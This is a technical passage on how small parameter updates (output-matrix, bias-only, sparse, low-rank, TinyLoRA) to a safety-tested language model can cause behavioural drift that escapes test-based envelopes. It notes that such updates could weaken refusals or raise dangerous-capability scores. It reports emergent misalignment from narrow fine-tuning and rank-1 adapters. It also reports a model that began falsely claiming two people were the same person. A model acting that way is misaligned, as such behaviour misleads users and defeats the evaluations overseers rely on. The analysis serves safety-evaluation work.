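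A final-layer update doesn't change the h vectors for a given text, so the developer can compute them once for the whole test suite and store them. Computing the drift from any proposed ΔW then takes one matrix multiplication per token, without another run through the 28 layers. This gives KL(p‖q) on the tested model's replies, but KL(q‖p) still requires new text from the updated model.

### Shared matrices and whole blocks

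The derivation assumes that h stays the same, an assumption that fails if the output matrix also serves as the embedding matrix. A changed row then alters the activations in every layer whenever its token appears in the text, and ‖Δw‖ g√d no longer bounds the effect.

Sharing is common in smaller models. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Qwen3 models up to 4 billion parameters share the two matrices, while those from 8 billion upwards keep them separate. GPT-2 and Gemma also share them, but Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 do not. A model's family name alone does not show whether it shares them, since *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 among the models that do.

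Lopardo and colleagues found that a matrix shared between input and output is shaped mostly by its output role. They compared versions of OLMo-1B with and without a shared matrix. After a linear alignment, the shared matrix had a similarity of 0.72 to the unshared version's output matrix and 0.53 to its input matrix. They traced this to early training, when the error signal from the output side is much stronger. If the same imbalance holds during a later update, training will adjust the rows to improve predictions and alter the inputs as a side effect.

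The bound still holds only if the text so far contains none of the tokens whose rows changed, because the first layer then receives the same vectors as before and h is unchanged. This helps when an update changes the rows of a few rare tokens, but ordinary training adjusts every row. The more general remedy is to copy the matrix before the update, freeze the copy used for the input, and change only the other. The model then needs more memory, and its configuration must no longer specify that the two matrices are shared.

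The bound also fails for studies that use "final layer" to mean the last transformer block, because changing that block changes h. In Qwen2.5-7B the block has about 233 million parameters, less than half as many as the output matrix. The final normalisation still limits the length of h, so no logit can move by more than 2‖w‖g√d. For a row of length 1.2 and a gain of 1, that limit is 144, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. An envelope should therefore name the output matrix and state that the final gains stay frozen.

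### What a new final layer can and cannot learn

A new output matrix changes only how the model uses the information already in h. If two prompts produce the same h, they get the same prediction whatever the developer does to the matrix. In the coding assistant, the update can make a library's name more likely wherever the frozen layers already indicate that an import is coming, but it cannot make those layers compute which of the library's functions suits the user's data.

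The older evidence comes from image classifiers, where training only the last layer is called linear probing. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared linear probing with training the whole network on ten datasets. On images like those in the training set, full training had an average accuracy of 85%, compared with 83% for linear probing. On images from a different source, full training had 59% and linear probing 66%. The paper explains this with a simplified two-layer network. Full training changes the internal features only along directions that occur in the training data, and the last layer adapts to the changed features, so it makes errors on inputs whose features have not changed in the same way.

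Linear probing avoids this damage, but full training did better on the unfamiliar images when the original features were poor or when the two sources were very similar. Training the last layer first and then the whole network gave the best average results on both kinds of image.

Retraining only the final layer can change a model's behaviour even though its features stay fixed. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background matched the bird 95% of the time. Accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land, was 74%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it rose to 94%. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. Retraining that layer on a small balanced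 set of pictures largely corrected the problem.

The same mechanism could undermine a safety test. If h carries information that the tested model does not act on, a new output matrix can make the model use that information, and might make refusals rarer without teaching the model anything new. Updating this matrix alone is less likely to add knowledge, but it could still improve results on hard problems by making the model write out more intermediate steps, since each step goes back through all the layers.

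Retraining the last layer cannot recover a feature that the network never learned properly. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on artificial images that paired a digit with a car or a truck. They found that when the digit predicted the label perfectly during training, the network did not learn the vehicles well enough for a new last layer to separate them. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data. They found that it could improve performance on the worst-performing group, but the retrained models still relied on misleading cues.

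More recent studies vary how much of the network is trained, though none of those described here uses a language model. *Domain-Adapted Fine-Tuning of ECG Foundation Models for Multi-Label Structural Heart Disease Screening* (2026) found that, in a model that processes heart recordings, training the top transformer block worked better than training only a new classifier on top of the frozen network. Training five or more blocks worked clearly better still.

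Training more of a network often causes more forgetting, meaning a loss of performance on earlier tasks. In *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026) found this general pattern, with a few reversals, when they increased the number of trainable blocks in a small image network from one to eight. Their network started from random weights, so its frozen layers held no earlier learning to protect. Their narrowest setting also trained a whole block, so the study is weak evidence about updating an output matrix alone.

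*What to Preserve, Where to Adapt* (2026) distinguishes where an update is made from how large it is. The study adapted a network from one set of gynaecological images to another and widened the trainable region in stages, from the middle of the network towards its input and output. Forgetting rose from about zero to 0.64, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score, but the average movement of the trained parameters stayed between 0.0043 and 0.0056. Two of the widening steps accounted for most of the increase in forgetting, raising it from 0.02 to 0.27 and then to 0.63.

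Training more layers does not consistently do more damage in every architecture. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) reports seven comparisons of trainable depth across four object detector designs. In two of them, OWLv2 and YOLOX, each increase in depth did more damage to what the detector could recognise outside its new task. On one dataset, depth alone explained only 5% of the variation in damage, while depth and how well each detector had learned its new task together explained 80%. A shallow update may therefore look safe partly because the detector has learned less of the new task.

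## Updating only bias terms

A change to the output matrix leaves the vector h unchanged, so limiting that change also limits the change in the logits. Changing a bias term earlier in the network alters h itself. A bias-only update can have a large effect, even though a bias is only a constant. Adding 100,352 biases to Qwen2.5-7B and training them raised its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 46.3% to 70.9%.

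### Shifting the stream and switching units

The simplest place for a bias is the output of a layer or of its fully connected network:

x ← x + FullyConnected(norm(x)) + b

The network adds the same b at every position in every text, exactly as a steering vector does.

A bias inside the fully connected network, ahead of its nonlinear function, affects which inputs make a unit respond. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a network with one input x between −2 and 2 and three ReLU units:

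y = ReLU(x + b₁) + ReLU(−x + b₂) − 2 ReLU(x + b₃)

The weights stay fixed and only the biases change.

| b₁, b₂, b₃ | Units that can respond | y at x = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, −2 | First and second | 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 | A V |
| 0, −2, −2 | First | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | A ramp |
| 0, −2, −1 | First and third | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | A peak at 1 |
| −2, −2, −2 | None | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | A flat line |

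A bias of −2 keeps a unit at zero for every allowed input, so the same weights can produce four different functions. A bias on the output y could only raise or lower the whole curve. Qwen2.5-7B uses a smooth function instead of ReLU, so a strongly negative bias brings a unit close to zero without switching it off completely.

In a deep network, an output bias also acts as an internal bias in later layers. If layer 1 adds b to the stream and a later layer multiplies the stream by a matrix W, the result is W(x + b) = Wx + Wb. Apart from the effect of normalisation, this is the same as adding Wb to the later layer's internal biases. A vector of 3,584 numbers cannot set the biases of 18,944 units independently, but it can shift all of them at once in every later layer.

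No units come after layer 28, so a bias b added there cannot switch any on or off. Its effect still depends on the text, because the final normalisation divides the sum of b and the stream vector x by its size, so a small b has ten times the effect when x is a tenth as long. A token's logit can move by up to 2‖w‖g√d · ‖b‖/‖x‖, where w is the token's row in the output matrix. With the earlier estimates of 1.2 for ‖w‖ and 330 for g√d, keeping every logit within 0.1 of its original value requires a b no longer than about 1/8,000 of the shortest stream vector that can occur. The guarantee is weaker still for biases in earlier layers, since each layer in between can amplify the shift. A constant added directly to the logits is much easier to bound, because no logit moves by more than the constant's largest entry, whatever the text.

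### Biases in attention

Attention can have three more biases, in the queries, keys and values. *BEFT* (Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar, 2025) works out what effect each can have.

A key bias changes the match between a query and the key of token j to

q · (kⱼ + b_k) = q · kⱼ + q · b_k

The extra term is the same for every token j. Adding the same constant to every input of a softmax doesn't change its output, so the key bias has no effect.

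A value bias passes straight through. Attention outputs a weighted average of the values, and the weights aⱼ sum to 1:

Σⱼ aⱼ(vⱼ + b_v) = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ + b_v

The value bias b_v passes through attention unchanged, whatever the attention pattern. A fixed matrix then maps it into the residual stream, where it acts as a steering vector.

A query bias changes the attention pattern because b_q · kⱼ differs between tokens. Huang and colleagues argue that its influence is small in practice because trained models usually concentrate their attention on a few tokens, and softmax responds weakly when its outputs are close to 0 or 1. This argument concerns small changes and does not supply a bound, since a large query bias can still redirect attention.

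Their experiments with OPT-6.7B, an older open model from Meta, are consistent with the algebra. They trained one kind of bias at a time, about 0.002% of the model's parameters, on a small amount of data. On a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the untrained model scored 61.2%. Training the key biases left the score at 61.2%, training the query biases raised it to 80.3%, and training the value biases raised it to 95.2%.

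The result for keys does not hold exactly for Qwen2.5-7B, because Qwen rotates each key after adding the bias, by an angle that depends on the key's position in the text. The extra term then varies from token to token and no longer cancels.

### Which models have biases

BERT has biases in its attention, fully connected and normalisation layers. Llama has none, as Lialin and colleagues found when they tried to compare bias-only training across models. T5 has them only in the part of attention that handles relative position. Qwen2.5-7B has 129,024 biases in its query, key and value projections.

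"Bias-only" can therefore describe two different updates to Qwen2.5-7B. One changes some of these existing biases, and the other adds 28 new vectors to the outputs of its layers or of their fully connected networks. For Llama, a bias-only update always adds parameters. An envelope should specify which biases it permits, because comparing only the parameters both versions share would miss a vector that exists in just one of them.

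### What biases can do in principle

Two theorems show that adjusting very simple parameters can, under the right conditions, make a network compute almost anything.

Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, study a network with one hidden layer. They draw all its weights at random, freeze them and adjust only the hidden biases. They prove that if the hidden layer is wide enough, some choice of biases will bring the network within any chosen error of a given continuous function everywhere on a closed, bounded set of inputs. This holds with at least any chosen probability below 1, and the width required is always finite.

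The proof extends the idea of the three ReLU units. An ordinary trained network can approximate the function, and a sufficiently wide random layer will by chance contain a near copy of each of that network's units. Strongly negative biases can then switch off all the other units in the layer.

The width this requires can be impractically large. Suppose each random weight has a 1% chance of landing close enough to its target. A unit with one input and one output has two weights, so about one random unit in 10,000 will match. A hidden unit in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 inputs and 3,584 outputs, so it needs at least 7,168 weights. The chance of a match is then at most one in 10¹⁴³³⁶, and each layer has only 18,944 such units. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their proof overestimates the necessary width by orders of magnitude, and they treat it only as proof that a solution exists.

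Their experiments needed far less width. A random network with 32,000 hidden units learned seven image-classification tasks, using the same frozen weights for all of them and a separate set of biases for each. On most tasks, it did about as well as a fully trained network of the same size, even though that network had roughly 25 million trainable parameters. The frozen weights still mattered. When Williams and colleagues trained only the biases of a recurrent network, which feeds its own state back as input, it could not reproduce a certain oscillation if its random weights were too small, although networks with the same number of trainable parameters and no frozen weights could reproduce it.

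Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers*, tune a scale as well as a bias for each unit. Each layer computes σ(ΓWx + β), where σ is ReLU, W is random and frozen, Γ contains one adjustable scale per unit and β contains the biases. They prove that tuning Γ and β can make this random network reproduce a target network exactly for all inputs of norm at most 1. If the target has width d, the random network needs twice as many layers and a width of d².

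To reproduce a d × d weight matrix, the construction places d² units between two random matrices. The biases keep these units in the range where ReLU leaves its input unchanged, and the units' d² scales provide one unknown for each entry of the target matrix. With random weights, the resulting equations have a solution with probability 1. The number of adjustable parameters is of the same order as in the target network, so the theorem doesn't show that a few parameters can replace many. For d = 3,584, each wide layer needs 12.8 million units. Giannou and colleagues show that extra depth can replace some of the width if the network has connections that skip layers.

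Neither theorem describes what a bias-only update can do to Qwen2.5-7B, whose width is fixed, whose weights come from training, and whose normalisation has scales but no biases. The theorems also concern which functions some setting of the parameters can produce, and ordinary training may never find that setting. But they do rule out any general argument that biases are too simple to change a network's function much. A useful limit has to account for the particular frozen weights and cap the size of the biases. For example, the construction of Williams and colleagues has to switch off nearly every unit, which a tight enough cap on the norm of the bias vector would prevent.

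### From BERT to mathematical reasoning

*BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) trained BERT's biases together with a new classifier for each task. The biases make up 0.09% of the smaller BERT model and 0.08% of the larger one. Across a set of language-understanding tasks, the smaller model averaged 82.4 with bias-only training and 82.3 with full training. Training the same number of randomly chosen parameters gave 78.5, and freezing BERT gave 62.1.

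Bias-only training did best when there was little training data, and full training overtook it on a question-answering task as the data increased. According to Lialin and colleagues, later studies found that BitFit did significantly worse than full training and other parameter-efficient methods in models with more than a billion parameters. The amount of data probably matters in these larger models too. Huang and colleagues found that, with little data, training only the value biases of OPT-6.7B scored 86.9 on the same kind of question-answering task, compared with 85.7 for LoRA.

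The two studies also show that the distance a parameter moves is a poor measure of its effect. Ben-Zaken and colleagues found that BERT's query biases and the biases in the middle of its fully connected networks moved the most. Huang and colleagues trained BERT's query and value biases separately and got higher accuracy from the value biases, even where the query biases moved further.

Reinforcement learning produced larger gains in newer models. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) added one trainable vector to the residual stream after each layer and froze everything else. The model wrote several solutions to each mathematics problem, and training made the rewarded ones more likely. A solution earned a reward only if it gave the correct answer inside a box, a standard mathematical format. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word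 problems, training these vectors raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 1.08% to 70.36%, compared with 76.49% for training all the weights and 74.24% for LoRA.

Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, trained bias vectors without using correct answers. They added one vector to the output of each of the 28 fully connected networks in Qwen2.5-7B. The model answered each problem 32 to 64 times, and training rewarded the solutions that agreed with the most common answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems, accuracy rose from 45.9% to 76.7%, while training all 7.6 billion parameters in the same way gave 77.0%. Because they had trained on those same 500 problems, they then froze the vectors and tested them on 4,500 other problems from the same collection, where accuracy rose from 46.3% to 70.9%.

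### What individual vectors do

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained one vector at a time to see what each contributes. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of the model with extra training in mathematics, a vector after the last layer closed about half the gap between the original model and full training. It mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without any vector, recovered about three quarters of the gain.

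In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector mainly promoted "Step" as the first word, and its benefit was smaller. With greedy decoding, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than using the vector. A likely reason is that the added word affects only the start of the answer, while the vector keeps shifting the logits for every later token.

The vector before the last layer raised Qwen's average over six mathematics benchmarks to 36.9%, compared with 29.4% for the last-layer vector and 14.3% for the original model. To trace the effect, Sinii and colleagues let the vector bypass different parts of the final layer. It kept more than half of its gain when it bypassed attention, which suggests that it acts mainly through the fully connected network. Most of the remaining gain came through the values of a single attention head and hardly depended on that head's attention weights. This matches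 the algebra of a value bias, which passes through attention unchanged whatever the weights are.

This vector also made the model more likely to write words that continue the work, such as "calculations" where it might have written "solution", and to add new lines and comments in Python code. In Llama, the vector kept about 70% of its gain when it bypassed attention, and no single head accounted for the rest.

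When a constant vector is added at one layer, its effect on later layers varies from token to token. Sinii and colleagues found that one layer later, the changes for different tokens still pointed in nearly the same direction. The directions spread out over the following layers, though they never became unrelated, and came closer together again near the output. Limiting the length of the added vector therefore doesn't by itself limit the change that reaches the output matrix.

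A vector's effect also depends on the model it is added to. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, vectors trained on the base Qwen2.5-7B gave the instruction-following version 55% of the improvement it got from its own vectors. Vectors trained on the mathematics version made the instruction-following version worse. A developer who replaces the underlying model but keeps the steering vectors needs to retest them on the new model.

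### Format or existing skill

Some of these gains come from learning to present an answer. Llama-3.1-8B's score of 1.08% on GSM8K is a poor measure of its ability to do school arithmetic, because a correct answer outside a box counted as wrong. The instruction-following version of the same model scored 66.03% before this training and 87.22% afterwards, the same as with full training. Training the base model on the easy GSM8K problems also raised its score on harder problems from 0.76% to 22.81%, slightly more than training on the harder problems. This suggests that much of what it learned was general, such as how to set out a solution and where to put the answer.

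The steering vectors also bring out skills that the model already has but uses unreliably. Before bias training, Qwen2.5-7B scores 73.4% on MATH-500 if it answers each problem many times and only its most common answer counts. That is only about three points below the result after training. Training therefore mostly made the model's first attempt match the answer it already gave most often.

When Vakada and colleagues rewarded agreement with the true answers instead of the majority answer, full training improved to 87.9%, but bias-only training remained at 75.5%. This also suggests that training only the biases limited how much the model could gain from correct labels, at least with that training method.

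An even simpler update has a smaller effect. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) trains a single vector and adds it to the logits at every step. This slightly improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on mathematics. The vector made digits, mathematical layout and a decisive end to the answer more likely, and restating the question less likely. LoRA did better because a fixed shift in the logits cannot adapt the reasoning to the problem.

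Sinii and colleagues conclude from their 2025 experiments that reinforcement learning amplifies reasoning skills already present in the model. They assume that a steering vector can only amplify existing features, but the theorem about random networks shows that biases in general don't have this limitation. The experiments therefore support the conclusion but don't prove it.

The distinction between teaching a skill and making an existing one reliable matters less for a safety test, because both cause behavioural drift. Suppose the 4,500 problems measured a dangerous ability and a developer had approved the model because it solved only 46.3% of them. After the update it would solve 70.9%, and the approval would rest on a result that no longer held. A change in format can also matter, for instance if it lets an automated grader or another program read answers that it previously rejected.

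Overall accuracy also hides much of the drift. Vakada and colleagues applied their method to a related model that answers questions about images. On one set of 448 logic problems, the update corrected 77 wrong answers and made 47 right ones wrong. The number of right answers rose by only 30, although 124 answers had changed between right and wrong.

A more worrying change appeared in 49 questions that asked for the age gap between two people in a photograph. Before training, the model mostly replied that it could not tell. Afterwards it answered "0" every time, and on the one question where this was correct, it justified the answer by falsely claiming that the two people were the same person. The training objective was agreement between the model's own answers, which a constant guess satisfies. The change added one correct answer to the score, but the model no longer admitted that it could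 not tell.

These experiments measured performance on reasoning and language tasks, so they do not show how bias-only training affects refusals or whether it can cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task leads to bad behaviour elsewhere.

### Why equal numbers of parameters have unequal effects

Vakada and colleagues compared their biases with a LoRA update that trained almost the same number of parameters. On MATH-500, LoRA raised Qwen2.5-7B to 69.3%, about seven points below the score with biases. Another method, which added a learned linear function of the residual stream to 14 layers, had 100,352 parameters, the same number as the biases. It averaged 73.9% at its best point in training but 67.0% at the end, with large differences between runs.

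Their explanation is accessible gradient energy. Let J be the quantity that training tries to increase, such as the average reward. The gradient g lists how fast J rises as each parameter increases. A restricted update can use only the part of g that lies in the permitted directions, written P_S g, and the accessible gradient energy is the squared length of that part:

E_S = ‖P_S g‖²

If the update is restricted to individual parameters, E_S is the sum of their squared gradient entries. Suppose a network has four parameters and the gradient is (3, 0.1, 0.2, 4). The energy is 9 + 16 = 25 for an update to the first and last parameters, and 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 for an update to the middle two. Both updates change two parameters, but the first has 500 times the energy.

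The energy gives a lower limit on the improvement from one training step. Assume that J is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. For any step d,

J(w + d) ≥ J(w) + g · d − (L/2)‖d‖²

A restricted gradient step is d = ηP_S g, where η sets its size. Since g · P_S g = ‖P_S g‖², substituting d gives

J(w + d) − J(w) ≥ η(1 − Lη/2) E_S

When η is at most 1/L, the improvement is at least (η/2)E_S. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula.

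An output bias can have a high energy because every token in the training examples contributes to its gradient. These contributions add up if most of them point in the same direction, but if they point in opposite directions they cancel, and the energy can be close to zero even though each token's gradient is large.

To test the idea, Vakada and colleagues trained a single bias vector of 3,584 parameters at each of nine layers, one layer at a time. Before training, they measured each vector's energy on 16 problems. The energies differed by orders of magnitude, and their ranking closely matched that of accuracy after training, with a correlation of 0.917. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* also found large differences between vectors of equal size, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score ranging from about 21% to 40% depending on the layer.

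This is the best available explanation of why the parameter count is misleading, though the direct evidence comes from only nine layers. The formula also describes a plain gradient step, whereas the experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the gradient for each parameter. The energy depends, too, on the scale at which the software stores a parameter. If it stores a tenth of the bias and multiplies by ten when the model runs, the gradient becomes ten times as large and the energy a hundred times as large, although the possible updates are the same. Comparing similar vectors at different layers is therefore safer than comparing biases with weights.

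The formula's main weakness as an envelope is that it gives only a lower bound on improvement in the objective that defines J, and does not cap behavioural drift. A bias with almost no energy for mathematics could still strongly affect refusals. A developer could instead compute the energy for a harmful objective, such as the probability of complying with a fixed set of dangerous requests. A high value would indicate that even a small update to those biases could weaken refusals, but a low value would not show that they were safe to change, because the gradient describes only the effect of small changes around the tested model's parameters.

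## Updating few weights or a low-rank part

A sparse update changes individual weights anywhere in the network, and a low-rank update changes whole matrices along a few directions. The effects of both are hard to bound for the same reason as changes to biases in early layers, because they pass through nonlinear layers. In experiments, very small updates of these kinds have ruined language models, improved their reasoning or made them give harmful answers.

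### Choosing the weights

A developer who wants to change 0.01% of Qwen2.5-7B's weights has to pick about 760,000 out of 7.6 billion. One method, DiffPruning, learns which weights to pick during training. It gives every weight a proposed change and a switch, penalizes each switch that is on, and keeps only the changes whose switches stay on. It therefore trains far more parameters than it changes.

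A cheaper method ranks the weights before training by their Fisher information:

Fᵢ = E[(∂ log p(y|x) / ∂wᵢ)²]

Here x is a piece of text, y is a next token sampled from the model's own prediction, and E averages over both. Opposing gradients from different examples cancel in the accessible gradient energy, which squares an average gradient, but not in Fisher information, which averages squared gradients.

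Fisher information also has a direct link to drift. If the developer moves each weight by a small amount δᵢ, and interactions between weights are negligible, then the KL divergence of a prediction is on average about

KL ≈ ½ Σᵢ Fᵢ δᵢ²

Moving a weight by 0.01 adds 0.005 to the divergence if its Fisher information is 100, but only 0.0000005 if its Fisher information is 0.01. Picking the weights with the highest Fisher information therefore lets training change behaviour the most per unit of movement. This helps the update learn, but it also means that a cap on movement limits drift less effectively.

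A third method trains only the weights that move furthest in full training. The developer trains every weight once, restores the original values, and trains again with only the selected weights free. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, tested a version of this method in which they selected every weight that a full run had changed and repeated the run with the others frozen. With DPO, the restricted model had the same values as the fully trained one in 94.0% of its weights and scored 1.6 points higher on average. With PRIME, the figures were 90.5% and 2.4 points. Part of that agreement is automatic, because the frozen weights were the ones that full training had left unchanged. Even so, a sparse update chosen in this way can reproduce nearly everything that full training does, including any unwanted change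 in behaviour.

### One direction, scaled by another

The simplest low-rank update has rank 1. It adds to W the product of a column vector b and a row vector aᵀ, so the layer's output becomes

(W + baᵀ)x = Wx + (a · x)b

A rank-1 update adds a fixed vector b, scaled by the dot product of the input and another fixed vector, a. A bias adds b unscaled. Suppose a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 2). The rank-1 update adds (0, 6) for the input (3, 1), (0, −2) for (−1, 4), and nothing for (0, 5). The bias adds (0, 2) for all three inputs.

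A rank-1 update to a 3,584 × 3,584 matrix has 7,168 trained parameters, twice as many as a bias on the same output, but it can change every weight in the matrix. A rank-16 LoRA update is a sum of 16 rank-1 updates.

The scaling makes a rank-1 update harder to test than a bias. A bias changes the computation at every token, so almost any text will show some of its effect, whereas a rank-1 update may have almost no effect until a text produces a vector with a large component along a. If a corresponds to medical questions, a test suite of coding requests could show no drift. Capping the lengths of a and b limits the change at that layer, because (a · x)b is never longer than ‖a‖‖b‖‖x‖, but later layers can still amplify the change, as they can with an early bias.

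Changing a single weight is also a rank-1 update. If the weight in row i and column j rises by δ, the layer adds δxⱼ to its i-th output. But a sparse update can have a high rank when it changes many weights. Changing only the diagonal of a 3,584 × 3,584 matrix alters 0.03% of its weights, yet it can affect the output in all 3,584 directions. An envelope that limits either the number of changed weights or the rank therefore doesn't limit the other.

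### One weight that ruins a model

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that setting a single weight to zero can destroy a model's ability to write text, and that doing so raised perplexity by three orders of magnitude. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gives to each correct next token, so a model with a perplexity of 10 does about as well as guessing evenly among ten tokens.

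Yu and colleagues at Apple call such a parameter a super weight and report that Llama-7B has one. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than the super weight, did little damage. Super weights are in the matrix that compresses a fully connected network's hidden units back into the residual stream, usually in an early layer. The weight produces one very large entry in the stream, which stays about the same size through the later layers whatever the prompt. This entry lowers the probability of very common words such as "the". Without it, those words take probability away from the ones that carry meaning.

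In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test on five models with published super-weight positions, and all five collapsed. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. When they removed the largest weights from five other models instead, they measured no effect. Size alone is a poor way to find super weights, so these models may still have them.

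Setting a weight to zero usually changes it more than training would. Subramanian and colleagues therefore also trained small sets of weights in OLMo-1B and tested the trained model on multiple-choice science questions, where random guessing would get about 25% right.

| What they trained in OLMo-1B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.65% |
| The 100 largest weights | 25.30% |
| The 4,096 largest weights | 26.30% |
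| 4,096 random weights in the compressing matrices | 64.18% |
| A rank-8 update to the same matrices | about 68.7% |

Training the 4,096 largest weights ruined the model, while training a random set of the same size improved it. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that important weights are not necessarily trainable. They used a single learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, so training the largest weights might have done less harm with smaller steps. Even so, a developer who has promised only to change no more than 4,096 weights could make either update without breaking the promise.

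### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number of trained parameters much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a matrix by

W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ, with R = Σᵢ vᵢPᵢ

U, Σ and V come from W. V holds the input directions that W amplifies most, U holds the corresponding output directions, and Σ holds the amount of amplification for each. The matrices Pᵢ are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers vᵢ, which many weight matrices share. In the main experiments the method kept two directions per weight matrix, so the change to each had rank at most 2.

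Reinforcement learning that trained just 13 parameters (26 bytes) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on the GSM8K word problems from 76% to 91%. With 120 parameters, it reached 95%. Supervised training on written solutions reached 83% and 84% with the same budgets. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training makes the model learn a solution's wording as well as its method, whereas a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per answer, all of it relevant to the task.

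"13 parameters" is the number of values trained, not the size of the change to the model. Each layer of Qwen2.5-7B has seven large matrices, and if the method adapts all of them in all 28 layers, the 13 parameters can alter about 6.5 billion weights. Training fewer parameters also does not necessarily move the weights more slowly. To compare updates with different numbers of trained parameters, *How Low Can You Go* (2026), a later study that includes tests of TinyLoRA, sets the learning rate so that each step moves the weights about equally far.

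The gain on GSM8K also depends on the starting point. In Morris and colleagues' second set of experiments, which used a different training and testing procedure, training 13 parameters raised the score from 88.2% to 91.8%. Some of the rise from 76% may therefore reflect the format of the answers. That explanation is weaker for harder tests. The score rose from 64.6% to 74.6% on MATH-500, and the average across six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the improvement from full training.

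Morris and colleagues think the model may already have the knowledge it needs and mainly learn a style, such as writing longer solutions. They also mention that Qwen's original training data may have included similar problems. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. All the tests were in mathematics, so they don't show whether training 13 parameters could change refusals as easily. If refusing also relies on abilities the model already has, there is no obvious reason it couldn't.

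### Weights that stay the same after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often leaves most weights unchanged even when the developer lets all of them change. Mukherjee and colleagues compared public models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5 to 96.0% of the weights had stayed the same, versus 6 to 15% after supervised training. The changed weights were spread across nearly all the matrices, and in the four models they checked, the average update had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank.

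Part of this pattern comes from how computers store the weights. Mukherjee and colleagues counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. The gap between neighbouring bf16 values shrinks with the weight, and for weights below about 0.002 it is smaller than that tolerance, so they missed some real changes. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a tolerance that scales with each weight and found, in a largely different set of models, that 36 to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 18.8% after supervised training.

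Rounding can also keep small weight changes from reaching the model that generates text. Training software commonly keeps a precise 32-bit copy of the weights and rounds it to bf16 for generation. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size disappears in the rounded copy. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which is typical for reinforcement learning, a weight of 0.02 would need about 60 steps in the same direction before its rounded value changed. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) found that each training step of Qwen3-1.7B changed only 0.4 to 0.5% of the rounded weights, while the 32-bit copy kept changing.

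When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity vanished. They still argue that rounding does not fully explain the sparsity. The 32-bit copy accumulates small changes, so repeated updates in the same direction eventually move a weight across a rounding boundary. A weight that never changes during a long training run must have received very small updates, or updates that cancelled out.

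Five runs from the same starting model, with different data and training methods, also tended to change the same weights. In one layer's query matrix, the overlap was 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. Rounding might account for some of that overlap too, since every run starts with the same large weights, which need the largest updates before their rounded values change.

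The share of weights that training changes also depends on the type of data. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised training on the model's own answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged in one model, whereas DPO on data unlike the model's own outputs left only about 7% unchanged. Longer training changes more weights, according to *Sparsity Curse* (2026), although the unchanged share levelled off near 80% in one of Mukherjee and colleagues' runs.

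This kind of sparsity describes what one run happened to do, so a developer can't treat it as a restriction. The next run could change different weights. If it starts from the 32-bit copy, many weights that look unchanged may already be close to a rounding boundary.

### Harmful answers outside the training task

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues (2025) reported it in models that were trained to write insecure code and then gave harmful answers to open-ended questions on subjects such as power and society. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reviews the work that followed. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by training on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and showed that a single rank-1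 adapter was enough to cause it.

A fixed vector can have a similar effect. Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) found that vectors that steer a model towards vulnerable code can also elicit harmful answers to unrelated questions. Korznikov and colleagues (2025) tested other kinds of vector and saw little spread from one domain to another.

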